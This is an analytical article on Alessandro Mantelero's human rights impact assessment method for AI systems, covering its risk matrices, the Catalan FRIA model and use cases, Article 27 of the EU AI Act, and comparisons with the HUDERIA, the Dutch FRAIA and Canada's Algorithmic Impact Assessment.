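# The influence and criticism of Alessandro Mantelero's human rights impact assessment for AI

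## What does Mantelero propose, and how does the assessment work?

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a procedure for finding, judging and reducing the harm that an activity may do to human rights. Companies have mostly used it for mines and other large projects in one region, and often only after problems had begun. Since 2018 Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin and an adviser to the Council of Europe on big data and AI, has been adapting it to AI systems. In his version, the assessment takes place before anyone uses the system and ends with a risk level, from low to very high, for each right the system could affect. He set out the method in four main texts, which do not fully agree, so the details of the method depend on which text a reader follows.

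### From data protection to human rights

Mantelero came to AI from privacy law. Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before risky processing of personal data. The article covers risks to people's rights and freedoms in general, so a DPIA could in principle address discrimination or free speech as well as privacy. Mantelero (2018), in *AI and Big Data*, found the practice narrower because the models that data protection authorities had issued by then did not adequately address ethical and social questions. His examples were predictive policing and credit scoring, where systems analyze groups and can harm people well beyond those whose data they use.

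Mantelero proposed a Human Rights, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (HRESIA) with two parts: a questionnaire that an organisation answers about its own project, and a committee of experts that the organisation convenes for that project. Organisations could choose whether to use it. Mantelero had earlier argued for a mandatory assessment, but businesses thought it too burdensome and complex, and he had met similar difficulties while helping to draft the Council of Europe's 2017 guidelines on big data.

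Three years later, Mantelero and Esposito (2021) gave the human rights part its working method in *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment (HRIA)*, which started from cases instead of a theoretical list of rights. Maria Samantha Esposito, Mantelero's colleague at Turin, reviewed more than 700 decisions and documents from data protection authorities in six countries to see which rights came up. Besides privacy, the authorities had worried about rights such as freedom of assembly, when someone collected the identities of people at a trade union rally or police flew drones over a demonstration, and freedom of religion, when cameras watched a place of worship. Some of these rights appeared in only a handful of decisions, which showed the limits of data protection law.

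Mantelero's 2022 book, *Beyond Data*, made this HRIA part of the wider HRESIA again. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). ("Fundamental rights" is the EU's name for human rights in its own law.) The requirement applies to certain deployers (organisations that use a high-risk AI system), namely public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and those that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) interpreted that article and adapted his method to it. He also intends the method for providers, the firms that develop AI systems or place them on the market, because they must consider fundamental rights in a separate conformity assessment.

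Mantelero rejected the argument, made while the Act was still a draft, that the DPIA made a FRIA superfluous. He replied that an assessor who looks at every right through a DPIA ends up justifying the decision in data protection terms, which hides the reasoning about other rights, and that in practice DPIAs contain very little about those rights. He also thought a FRIA could not simply copy the older HRIA. Companies treat an HRIA as advice and choose which recommendations to follow, whereas a deployer must act on the results of a FRIA. An AI product also tends to affect a few rights in many countries, while a mine affects many rights in one place. For such products, Mantelero and Esposito wanted a much smaller assessment than the traditional study, which takes eight to twelve months.

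### The three stages

The assessment begins with planning and scoping, which is mostly desk work. The assessors describe the system, its purposes, the data it collects, the countries where people will use it and the parties responsible for it. They list the people whose rights it may affect (the rightsholders), the rights themselves, the relevant courts and case law, and existing safeguards. They also decide whom to consult, including affected communities and suppliers.

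In the 2024 version, assessors must also ask whether the task needs AI at all. Mantelero puts this question right after the general description of the system and again at the end, when assessors know the risks and can judge whether a solution without AI would achieve the same result more safely. The 2021 scoping questions, which were not meant to be complete, do not include it.

He also wants assessors to grade only the prejudice to rights that comes from problems in a system's design, functioning or context. An automated decision on free health care, for example, always affects the right to health because of what it decides. Assessors would not grade that general effect, but they would grade the effect of a bias that wrongly denies care to some patients.

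In the next stage, risk analysis, experts estimate how likely and how severe the harm to each right would be. They draw on comparable cases, scenarios of use and, especially for severity, court decisions, and stakeholders can help. Mantelero does not believe that this analysis can be done with a questionnaire. The AI Act requires the EU's AI Office to produce one, and he accepts it as an aid to scoping and some of the data collection, but he objects to reducing the FRIA to a questionnaire and objects even more to automating the FRIA.

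In the last stage, risk management, the organisation changes the system or its own use of it. It prevents the risks it can and mitigates the rest. The assessors then grade the risks again to show that the measures worked. All three stages start over when the technology, the setting or the surrounding society changes so much that the earlier findings no longer hold.

Article 27 does not prescribe the grading, and Mantelero concedes that it is less detailed than the version the European Parliament proposed. He derives the full procedure from the article's purpose and from general risk management practice. His interpretation sometimes stretches the ordinary meaning of the words. For example, the article calls for measures to be taken if the risks materialise, which sounds like a plan for after the harm. Mantelero argues that a risk materialises as soon as a deployer designs a specific use of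 the system, so the duty to act arises then. This reading suits a preventive law.

### Four variables and three matrices

Behind each risk level stand four judgements. Probability is the chance that the adverse consequences occur. Exposure is the share of the people potentially at risk whom the harm could reach. Gravity is the seriousness of the harm to the right, and effort is what it would take to overcome that harm and reverse its effects. Mantelero and Esposito defined four levels for each:

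| Variable | Low (1) | Medium (2) | High (3) | Very high (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Improbable | May occur | Highly probable | Highly likely |
| Exposure | Few or very few of the group | Some | The majority | Almost everyone |
| Gravity | Minor harm | Significant harm | Serious harm | Serious, even irreversible harm |
| Effort | No real problem, such as time spent correcting data | A few difficulties, such as extra costs or stress | Serious difficulties, such as economic loss or worse health | Perhaps impossible, as with lasting illness or death |

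Exposure depends heavily on the choice of group. If a government uses AI to allocate aid to families with three or more children, Mantelero counts only those families. Gravity depends on the intensity, consequences and duration of the violation, and on whether the people concerned are vulnerable or dependent. The 2021 definitions overlap a little, since irreversible harm raises both gravity and effort.

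The assessors then combine the variables in pairs:

- likelihood = A (probability, exposure)
- severity = B (gravity, effort)
- risk to the right = C (likelihood, severity)

A, B and C are lookup tables, or risk matrices. Each has four rows and four columns, and the colour of each cell shows which of four levels it belongs to. Mantelero prefers a 4 × 4 matrix because it has no middle row for hesitant assessors to choose by default, and because it avoids unnecessary distinctions at the lower end of the scale, which matters less to a law concerned with high risk. Experts may design a different matrix for a particular case, provided that they record their choices.

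The texts differ on whether these tables should use numbers. In 2021 the levels had scores from 1 to 4, which the authors combined on what they called a cardinal scale, whose numbers represent measured amounts. The 2022 book kept this arrangement. By 2024 Mantelero had rejected it, writing that nobody can measure how far a credit scoring system discriminates in the way a sensor measures the temperature of a room. He now wants an ordinal scale, which ranks levels without measuring the distance between them, and descriptive labels in the cells. For example, the cell of his severity matrix where high gravity meets medium effort is labelled "Medium/H", and its colour shows the resulting level.

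### The talking doll

Mantelero and Esposito tried the method on Hello Barbie, an internet-connected doll that Mattel had already taken off the market. The doll recorded what a child said to it, sent the recording to a cloud service and answered with one of more than 8,000 scripted lines. Parents could listen to the recordings. Mantelero and Esposito imagined that the manufacturer had assessed the idea in advance, and identified three areas of concern: privacy and data protection (treated as one), freedom of thought, and psychological and physical safety.

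For privacy, they rated the probability as high because children would talk to the doll at length and largely unsupervised, while the company collected and kept the data. They rated exposure as very high because the default settings put every user at risk. In the first matrix, high probability and very high exposure gave a very high likelihood. They rated gravity as high because the users were young children, the talk could reveal sensitive information, and third parties would process it, partly abroad. Effort was medium because parents could supervise the doll and the company could erase data. In the second matrix, high gravity and medium effort gave medium severity. In the third, very high likelihood and medium severity gave a high risk.

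The authors then considered possible safeguards, including scripted lines that do not invite personal disclosures, speech functions that stay off until a parent enables them, a button the child must press to talk, a way for parents to delete recordings, encryption, and a ban on using the conversations for marketing. With these in place, they lowered probability and exposure to low and gravity to medium. Effort stayed at medium because someone could still hack the doll.

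| Right | Likelihood, before → after | Severity, before → after | Risk, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | Very high → medium | Medium → medium | High → medium |
| Freedom of thought | Medium → low | Low → low | Medium → low |
| Psychological and physical safety | Low → low | Medium → medium | Medium → medium |

In the discussion of privacy, the final likelihood is first given as low, but the next step and the summary table treat it as medium. This error doesn't change the result, because low likelihood with medium severity also gives medium risk, as the safety row shows.

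The severity scores are more curious because they come from neither adding nor multiplying the levels. They fall from 5 to 3 as the pair of levels goes from high and medium (3 and 2) to medium and medium (2 and 2). Adding the levels would give 5 and 4, and multiplying them would give 6 and 4. The scores therefore reflect the authors' judgement, which makes the later move to labels seem more candid.

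The case is a modest test of the method. Mantelero and Esposito note that their ranking, which puts privacy first, matches the history of the real doll, whose buyers and critics worried most about personal data and hacking. But they knew that history when they assigned the levels, and they had to infer what parents and regulators would have told the manufacturer. The example does show how the steps connect, and where assessors must use their judgement and might disagree.

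A single product is also easier to assess than a project that combines many systems. Mantelero and Esposito use the abandoned Sidewalk project, a plan by a subsidiary of Google's parent company for a data-driven district on Toronto's waterfront, to argue that assessing each application separately is not enough for such projects. The effects accumulate, especially if one company runs most of the technology. Mantelero and Esposito would therefore add an assessment of the whole project, closer to the traditional HRIA with its fieldwork and consultations.

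### No overall score, and few excuses

The doll's summary table also included an overall rating across all three areas, which fell from between medium and high to between medium and low. Mantelero and Esposito called such an average "somewhat imprecise" because it treats all rights as equally important, but they accepted that it might be useful if future laws required a single rating.

Three years later Mantelero ruled out a composite index, which gives a single score for several rights. Such an index is technically easy to make, he wrote, but it conflicts with how the law treats rights, because each right deserves protection on its own account. A credit scoring system that discriminates does not become acceptable because it keeps personal data very safe, but an average would let the good result offset the bad one. For the same reason, he rejects a score that merges the FRIA with the conformity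 assessment. He does allow a radial graph with one axis for each right, so that designers can see where to intervene first and compare versions of a system.

A high risk to a right can still be lawful. The law may require the harmful feature, or another right or interest may prevail in a balancing test, the legal procedure for deciding whether a restriction is necessary and proportionate. Mantelero calls these exclusion factors and keeps them out of the matrices. The assessors grade the harm first and only then ask whether something justifies it. If they counted the benefits earlier, a serious but justified harm would look like a small one. This order also separates his approach from an ordinary comparison of risks and benefits, in which a company's economic interest could have the same standing as a person's right.

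Mantelero is stricter still about mitigation. In a footnote to the 2024 article, he counts only measures that make the harm less likely. He reasons that softening the consequences means accepting that some violation will remain, which is unacceptable in a human rights assessment. He had not applied this rule to the doll, where the safeguards lowered gravity as well as likelihood. The rule is also hard to reconcile with another footnote in the same article, where he says that people can sometimes mitigate and reverse harm to rights on the spot, as when a teacher steps in after a classroom robot has used discriminatory language. Assessors therefore consider reversibility when they grade the severity of a risk, but they cannot count a new measure that makes harm easier to reverse as mitigation.

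### Ethics, experts and the public

The grades apply to the human rights part of HRESIA. Ethical and social values vary too much between communities to serve as a common standard. Mantelero and Esposito held that only human rights can provide a uniform reference across cultures, and that ethics complements them. In his foreword to *Beyond Data*, Joe Cannataci, a former UN Special Rapporteur on privacy, describes the combination as joining universal rights to a society's local values. Assessors identify the relevant rights, define the values that matter in the community, and apply both to the system being assessed.

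Mantelero offers no standard design for the expert committee. Summarising his earlier work in 2024, he said that the right arrangement depends on the product, its effects and the organisation. The experts may be internal or external, lay people may sit with them, and the committee may decide by consensus or by majority. He does recommend that the experts disclose how confident they are, how good their evidence is and how far they agree.

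Mantelero himself describes public participation as underdeveloped. The European Parliament had wanted most deployers to notify stakeholders, involve representatives of the affected groups as far as possible, and give the bodies they consulted six weeks to respond. The adopted Act says only that deployers "could involve" such people, and it says so in a recital, which explains the law without creating duties. Mantelero regrets this, but he also sees a problem that a stronger clause would not have solved. An AI system can sort people into groups that exist only in its own classifications, and it is hard to say who could speak for such a group when its members may not know they belong to it.

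## Who has adopted the approach, and what does it cost to use?

The main adopter of Mantelero's method is the data protection authority of Catalonia, which tried it on real AI projects and published it as a model for others. Regulators elsewhere now recommend that model. But almost all the published evidence of its use still comes from the Catalan trial, and nobody in the EU has to carry out an assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act until December 2027.

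### The Catalan model

The talking doll was an exercise, but in Catalonia Mantelero worked with organisations that had their own AI projects. APDCAT, the Catalan Data Protection Authority, runs a network called DPD en xarxa for data protection officers, who oversee their organisations' compliance with privacy law. Mantelero led the network's first working group. According to APDCAT, eleven officers from public bodies and companies took part. The authority presented the result to the Parliament of Catalonia on 28 January 2025.

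*Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) presents the method, a blank template and four use cases. Mantelero's co-authors came from two universities, the bank CaixaBank and the town council of Sant Feliu de Llobregat. The method is essentially the same as in his 2024 article.

The template opens with a questionnaire on the system and its data, the relevant rights and laws, existing controls, and the stakeholders and suppliers. The matrices come next, followed by two tables in which assessors record their safeguards and the remaining risk to each right. The questionnaire omits a question Mantelero stressed in 2024, whether the task needs AI at all, although according to the accompanying text, planning starts with an analysis of needs.

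The use cases cover a platform that predicts which students will drop out, a tool that helps a personnel department fill vacancies, a system that guides cancer treatment from medical images, and a voice assistant for older people. In each case, an expert inside the organisation, usually the data protection officer, drafted the analysis and discussed it with a specialist in the method. Experts from all the participating organisations then debated it, and the organisation's own experts made the final revision.

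Mantelero and colleagues printed the cases as the participants wrote them and do not offer them as best practice. They left out other cases for confidentiality, including some in which they say the assessment had a real effect on the design. That is unfortunate, because those cases would have been useful evidence.

### A platform for predicting dropouts

The student platform was a planned system for universities. It would estimate each student's risk of dropping out, using records of earlier students and the student's own school data, enrolment form, results and personal circumstances. Tutors would use the estimate when advising students, and the software would make no decisions itself.

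The assessors went through the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and found four rights at risk. For private life, for example, they rated the probability of harm as high, because the platform would bring together information that universities had so far handled separately. Exposure was very high because the platform would monitor every student. Gravity and effort were both low, since staff would use the information only for their educational duties and already had to protect students' rights. The full results were:

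| Right | Likelihood, before → after | Severity, before → after | Risk, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Medium → medium | Medium → low | Medium → low |
| Private and family life | Very high → high | Low → low | Medium → medium |
| Protection of personal data | High → medium | Medium → medium | Medium → medium |
| Non-discrimination | High → medium | Medium → medium | Medium → medium |

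The final risk level stayed the same for three of the four rights. The safeguards lowered the likelihood of harm to each by one level, but the last matrix is too coarse to show the improvement. Only the risk to dignity fell, because the assessors lowered its severity. That is hard to reconcile with Mantelero's 2024 rule, which counts only measures that make a harm less likely. The assessors named the remaining risk as one of the hardest things to judge.

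The changes to the design are more informative than the levels. The original plan had dashboards that marked each student in green, yellow or red, with red for a student whose predicted risk of leaving was above 50%. During the discussions the participants made three changes:

- Only tutors would see the full dashboards.
- Teachers would see combined results for their classes, so that they would not unconsciously stigmatise a few weak students.
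- Students would not see the dashboards at all, because a colour that judged their progress could cause stress or anxiety.

The participants also decided against using health data about students with disabilities or special educational needs. They noticed that the model would have no data on events such as the death of a close relative, so they advised staff to look into each student's situation individually.

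This is good evidence that an assessment can change a system before anyone uses it. It is weaker evidence that the matrices help, since the changes came from a discussion among people from different organisations, who might have agreed on them without grading anything. The completed form also has gaps. Mantelero wants assessors to judge severity in light of court decisions, but the assessors wrote "not applicable" in the entry for the most relevant decisions. They named families and teachers as people to involve, but only experts took part in the four steps.

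It is also not entirely clear which rights were at stake. The assessors considered the right to education but set it aside because the platform does not restrict access to education. But Meritxell Borràs, APDCAT's director, told the Catalan newspaper ARA that the traffic-light colours had discouraged both teachers and students and had affected the right to education (*The Catalan model that should prevent AI from violating your rights*, 2025). She also said that the cancer project's system had learned only from white patients, and that this finding led the project to extend its study to other continents.

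### Recommendations, translations and use

Outside Catalonia, the Croatian data protection authority, AZOP, has gone furthest in adopting the approach. It published a Croatian translation of the whole guide, including the use cases. For AZOP's *AI workshop* (2025), the organisers invited participants to bring their own AI projects and planned to apply the template to two or three. A training exercise like this is closer to real use than a translation is, but it still falls short of an assessment that an organisation uses to make a decision.

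APDCAT has made both stronger and weaker claims about the model's spread. In its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), it wrote that the Catalan government, several other Catalan institutions, and the Croatian and Basque authorities had adopted the model. In its report on a workshop in Gibraltar, it said that Croatia and Malta recommend the model to organisations, and that it had signed agreements with its counterparts in Brazil and the Basque Country to make it the reference model there. By November 2025, ARA had reported that Croatia, Malta, Brazil and the Basque Country had all adopted it.

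"Recommend" seems the safer word, because a regulator can endorse a template without using it or requiring others to, and none of these statements mentions a completed assessment outside Catalonia. The Catalan government's role is also less settled than the prize entry implies. According to APDCAT, Borràs told a conference of European regulators in Georgia that the government was incorporating the model into its plans for governing AI, which is a step before using it.

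APDCAT has kept working on the model and, at a meeting of the Ibero-American Data Protection Network in Brazil, reported five use cases and invited the other authorities to propose more. In October, Rijo (2026) reported in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* on a free desktop program for Windows, macOS and Linux that rates four risk indicators for each affected right. The program makes the method easier to try, but its release does not show how many organisations have done so.

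### Mantelero's part in European policy

Mantelero's influence is easiest to establish in texts he helped to write, such as the Council of Europe's 2017 guidelines on big data. A more recent example is *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which contains advice from the European Commission's research department for researchers who apply for or receive EU funding. He prepared the note with the support of a Commission official, and it appeared in May under the Commission's name.

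Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, described the Commission's method for EU-funded researchers as rating likelihood and severity for each right on a four-level scale, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. These are the main features of Mantelero's 2024 version. The Commission's note includes a legal notice that it is not official EU guidance and creates no new obligations, so his method has reached researchers as advice.

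His influence on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) is harder to judge. The agency invited him to an expert meeting in Vienna on 10 October 2024, while it was studying how organisations assess high-risk AI. DigiMed, Mantelero's own centre in Turin, reports in *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* that he argued for a template that explains how to assess risk, and against an automated toolkit with long lists of questions about each right.

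FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports Mantelero's view that organisations need a method. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the agency interviewed developers and users of AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. None assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mostly at data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, though some also checked for bias. But the interviews took place before the AI Act's assessment duties applied, and many interviewees were still waiting for guidance.

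At the time of the report, FRA was also helping the AI Office to develop the official questionnaire. Neither Mantelero's presence in Vienna nor the choice of a questionnaire, which the AI Act requires, shows whether either body took his advice.

### Article 27 at the end of 2026

Mantelero's known role in relation to Article 27 is as a critic and interpreter. In his 2024 article, he judged that the final negotiations had narrowed the duty and left out detail that organisations needed. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, explained the law as a familiar kind of compromise. He argued that legislators often tolerate a young technology's side effects in return for its later benefits, then impose stricter rules once safety becomes cheaper, as they did with steam power. He called the Act's protection of rights minimalist and wanted a more coherent framework that combines its various assessments,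 with their scope and criteria better defined.

The EU has since delayed the duty under Article 27. Deployers were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) identifies the postponement of the rules for high-risk systems as the most consequential change in the amendments.

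The AI Office has issued its questionnaire only as a draft. The European Commission published *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* on 16 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. The AI Office is also looking for deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems. The questions follow the structure of Article 27, and the final version will also be available as an automated tool.

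Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and report the results to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Deployers therefore cannot use the Catalan template instead. An organisation could still use the Catalan matrices to work out its answers, and this may become the model's main use under the Act.

Mantelero's method will compete with *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published in December 2025, mainly for public authorities. The guide divides the work into five phases, compared with Mantelero's three, and includes a questionnaire developed with extensive help from the organisation AlgorithmWatch and the researcher Michele Loi. ECNL thanks several other specialists by name, but not Mantelero. Mantelero and ECNL both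 warn against reducing the assessment to a checklist, but that worry is common in the field, so the guide is best treated as a separate method.

### Time, duplication and small organisations

Businesses have long complained that assessments are too burdensome, and Mantelero's most concrete answer comes from the Catalan project. He and his colleagues report that people with suitable experience can complete a first round of assessment, mitigation and reassessment in two or three meetings of three hours each. They conclude that a well-designed FRIA does not impose an excessive burden, and DigiMed's *FRIA model* repeats this conclusion.

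Six to nine hours is far less than the months a traditional human rights study takes, but the estimate comes from the method's designers and counts only time in meetings. If five people attended every meeting, the total would be 30 to 45 working hours. Drafting the first analysis, consulting the people affected and rebuilding the software could all add to that.

The participants also had advantages that other organisations may lack. A specialist in the method reviewed their drafts, and colleagues from other organisations commented on them. The company behind the personnel tool had already built 144 controls from the Spanish data protection agency's guide into its AI development procedures, and it had separate teams for law, data and information security. Few small public bodies could match those resources, although the involvement of Sant Feliu de Llobregat's town council suggests that a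 local authority can carry out an assessment with help.

People with "suitable experience" may be the scarcest resource. FRA found that many organisations in high-risk areas do not know how to assess these risks systematically. The Catalan participants who assessed the student platform reached a similar conclusion from their own work and listed fundamental rights training for everyone involved among the needs they identified. A small organisation would have to train its staff or hire someone, and the meeting hours do not include that expense.

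Duplication with the DPIA is easier to solve. Where a DPIA already meets one of Article 27's requirements, the Act lets the FRIA build on it. Before the project began, the company with the personnel tool had already included a statement on other fundamental rights in its DPIA. The Catalan network has since combined the two procedures in DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, so an organisation can describe its system once for both. However, the combined form is 64 pages long, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of a light procedure, and organisations still have to analyse each right.

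Some critics want a more extensive assessment, which would cost more. Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, a report for the Spanish consumer federation CECU, call for the participation of affected groups, outside oversight and documentation that others can examine. They accept that participation will need additional funding, but argue that early review can prevent harm, scandal and the costs that follow. The Catalan estimate, which is for a smaller assessment, shows that a team of experts can work quickly, but not how much it would cost to involve students, patients or benefit claimants.

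In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the AI Act for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and regards the Omnibus as little more than a delay. Raposo is objecting to the Act as a whole, and Russo Botero and Scott's concerns about resources are about FRIAs in general. The businesses that resisted a mandatory assessment came closer to criticising Mantelero's own work, but they did so before he developed the present method.

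Mantelero responds to the general objection by arguing that leaving detail out of the law makes compliance harder. Each organisation must then work out for itself which factors to consider and how to grade them, or pay someone to do it, even if a short article looks less burdensome. FRA's interviews lend this some support, since uncertainty about how to meet the Act's requirements was a common concern. The argument is strongest for small bodies, which are least able to invent a method. It also depends on non-specialists being able to use the detail, which the Catalan trial did not test.

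## How does it compare with the HUDERIA, the Dutch FRAIA and Canada's assessment?

There are three official alternatives to Mantelero's method: the HUDERIA (written for the Council of Europe), the Dutch government's FRAIA, and Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). In his 2024 article he criticised all three, mostly for how they grade harm. The Council of Europe and the Dutch government have since issued new versions, and his main objections to the HUDERIA no longer apply.

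### Raising awareness and estimating risk

Mantelero divides the existing tools into two kinds. Awareness-raising tools use questions to help the people who build or buy a system notice what it might do to others. Risk-based tools estimate the size of each risk and whether a safeguard reduces it. Most tools mix the two, and Mantelero himself uses questions in the planning stage. He counts the HUDERIA, the FRAIA and Canada's assessment among the few that go beyond raising awareness, but he thinks they estimate risk badly.

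Mantelero doesn't rely on a questionnaire, mainly because an organisation can complete one without connecting its answers. It can list the affected rights in general terms, then some safeguards, without showing that the safeguards lower the risks. Fixed questions also suit AI poorly, because the harm depends on the technology, the setting and the people involved. For example, AI surveillance cameras may record continuously or only when something moves, and they may or may not recognise faces. The same cameras raise different problems in a high-crime neighbourhood, a school and a border post. As with any questionnaire, the designers may also choose the questions badly, and respondents tend to confirm what they already believe.

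These arguments are sensible, but Mantelero does not test them by comparing a questionnaire with an expert assessment of the same system. He also concedes that a standard checklist would make sense if lay people carried out the assessment, but he rejects lay assessment because it would make the results worse. Many small organisations have no expert, however, and without a questionnaire they may do no assessment at all.

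### The HUDERIA's original index

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, drafted the HUDERIA in 2021. The proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022), starts with a preliminary analysis. The project team answers questions about its system and rates the likelihood of a list of possible harms. Each harm then receives a risk index number:

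- severity = gravity + number of people affected
- risk index number = severity + likelihood

| Variable | Lowest level | Second level | Third level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Minor harm (1) | Serious but temporary harm (2) | Critical, enduring harm (3) | Catastrophic harm, such as death or irreversible injury (4) |
| People affected | Up to 10,000 (0.5) | 10,001 to 100,000 (1) | 100,001 to 1 million (1.5) | Over 1 million (2) |
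| Likelihood | Unlikely (1) | Possible (2) | Likely (3) | Very likely (4) |

Severity can therefore reach 6 points and likelihood 4. A total of 5 or less means low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high.

The Turing team explained most of these choices. It added the scores because it took the levels to be roughly logarithmic, with each level a multiple of the one below, so that adding scores corresponds to multiplying the underlying amounts. It gave gravity and likelihood each twice the weight of the number of people affected because it considered them essential to any risk. It let severity outweigh likelihood because UN guidance treats severity as the predominant factor in human rights risk. The team took part of its likelihood table from Mantelero and Esposito, but moved the number of people affected from likelihood to severity.

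Mantelero objects that nothing justifies the ratio of 6 to 4. He is right about the exact figures, since the UN guidance supports giving severity more weight but not one and a half times as much. He also objects that the gravity scale ties a harm's seriousness to its duration, so a critical harm is always enduring and a catastrophic one always irreversible. A merely serious harm can also be irreversible. His own definitions also mix seriousness with duration, though less. But he grades the effort needed to undo a harm separately, so assessors can record that a moderate harm will be hard to undo.

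Mantelero finds the resulting matrix polarised, with little room for medium risk. Of its 36 cells, 9 are low, 7 moderate, 11 high and 9 very high, so it is skewed towards high risk more than it is polarised. The Turing team intended this as a precaution, and Mantelero's own matrix also puts more emphasis on high risks. He is right that the matrix omits a possible severity score of 2, but this is easy to fix because the formula still works. The team makes a more awkward mistake in its own example, where it rates a serious harm that is likely and affects up to 10,000 people as high risk, although the formula gives 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

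The best defence of the index is that it is only meant to help a team decide how much consultation and risk management a project needs. In the full assessment that follows, the team reconsiders how serious the harm is with the people affected and looks at whether it can be reversed. The index also scores each harm separately, and the general recommendations are based on the highest score. That answers part of Mantelero's objection to composite scores, although the draft still groups several rights under broad principles. An early score can still do damage if it leads a team to consult too few people.

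### What the Council of Europe changed

Under the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), assessors consider four variables: scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability. There is no fixed index, and assessors may combine the variables with numbers, a matrix or a qualitative procedure. The publication has two parts, neither of them binding. According to the publication, the Committee of Ministers approved both, but in the decision on the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026) the ministers' deputies only "took note" of the second.

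This removes the disputed weighting and the fixed pairing of gravity with duration. The method also no longer uses bands of absolute numbers, although examples of small and large systems still use headcounts. Assessors must also consider exposure, which the Council of Europe now defines as the proportion of a group that a system harms. This definition is close to Mantelero's. But the main variables come from UN guidance on business and human rights, so the resemblance does not show that his criticism caused the change.

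Some of Mantelero's objections still apply to the HUDERIA. It still covers democracy and the rule of law, and he doubts that anyone can define a benchmark for the level of democracy or measure how far one AI system affects it. It also has teams ask early on whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, whereas he wants them to grade the harm before considering any justification. The HUDERIA's new flexibility also opens it to a criticism he made of UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, that it doesn't explain how its variables combine. Mantelero lets experts change his matrix too, but he gives them a default one.

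### The FRAIA and the test of proportionality

The FRAIA, known in Dutch as the IAMA, has a different aim, which is to help the people involved in a government algorithm discuss it and reach a decision. Utrecht University developed it for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. Dialogic, a firm that worked on the new edition, writes in *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA)* that the FRAIA should prevent an organisation from rushing an algorithm into use without examining the consequences.

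Hooghiemstra & Partners, who evaluated the first edition, divide it into four parts:

- **Why:** the reasons for using an algorithm, the public values behind it and its legal basis.
- **What:** the algorithm and its data, including bias, data quality and security.
- **How:** the use of the results, human supervision, transparency and auditing.
- **Human rights:** the rights affected, the seriousness of the interference and its justification.

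In the last part, assessors judge how far the algorithm affects the core of a right. A serious interference needs a justification, a moderately serious one needs due diligence, and a less serious one has no specific conditions.

Mantelero considers the FRAIA a possible model for the planning stage, but criticises it for addressing rights only after the why, the what and the how. He argues that all three involve effects on rights, and that assessors should return to these effects as the design changes. He also notes that questions on matters such as data security are not linked to particular rights. A security flaw may harm people's rights in one system, for example by exposing medical records, but not in another.

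His most convincing objection is that the grades leave out likelihood. A risk, such as a system turning out to be biased, may or may not happen, whereas an interference, such as a system collecting data on every resident, does happen. The first edition gives the same grade to two systems that could produce equally serious bias, even if one almost certainly will and the other almost certainly won't.

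Mantelero is less convincing when he objects that the FRAIA weighs rights against effectiveness. Under Article 52 of the EU Charter, a limitation of a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary and proportionate, and serve either an objective of general interest or the rights of others. Effectiveness belongs in this test, because a system that does not achieve its purpose cannot be necessary. The FRAIA demands more rigorous evidence of effectiveness when a system seriously interferes with a right, which makes that system harder to justify.

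Mantelero worries that organisations will stop there. In his example, proof that tracking drivers in real time makes traffic management cheaper does not reduce the intrusion or show that it is proportionate. He also dislikes that the FRAIA sets rights beside other "interests, objectives, and public values". This is a fair warning about careless use, but the Charter lets some public objectives justify limiting a right, so an assessor cannot leave them out. Mantelero considers the FRAIA's requirement of a clear legal basis unnecessary, but the Charter supports it, because the FRAIA is for public authorities, which need a basis in law when they restrict a right.

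Mantelero was writing about the first edition of the FRAIA. Gerards, Muis and colleagues published the second, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, in February 2026 and still describe it as an instrument for discussion and decision-making. According to the government website NL Digital Government, the tool now aligns with Article 27 of the AI Act and marks the questions that relate to the Act. Article 27 requires deployers to identify specific risks of harm, so Gerards, Muis and colleagues had good reason to address how likely those harms are.

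### Canada's points

Canada's AIA is the purest scoring system of the three. Government departments answer questions about an automated decision system and receive points under six headings. In the version that Mantelero consulted in February 2024, the maximum was 126:

| Heading | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 44 | 35% |
| Impact | 42 | 33% |
| Project | 27 | 21% |
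| System, algorithm and decision together | 13 | 10% |

By Mantelero's count, fundamental rights carry at most 20 of the 42 points for impact in Canada's assessment, and 16% of all its points. Even this overstates their weight, because one of the five questions behind the figure concerns the environment. The other four cover rights and freedoms; equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; health and well-being; and economic interests. Because equality and privacy share a question, a single answer can combine a severe effect on one with a slight effect on the other.

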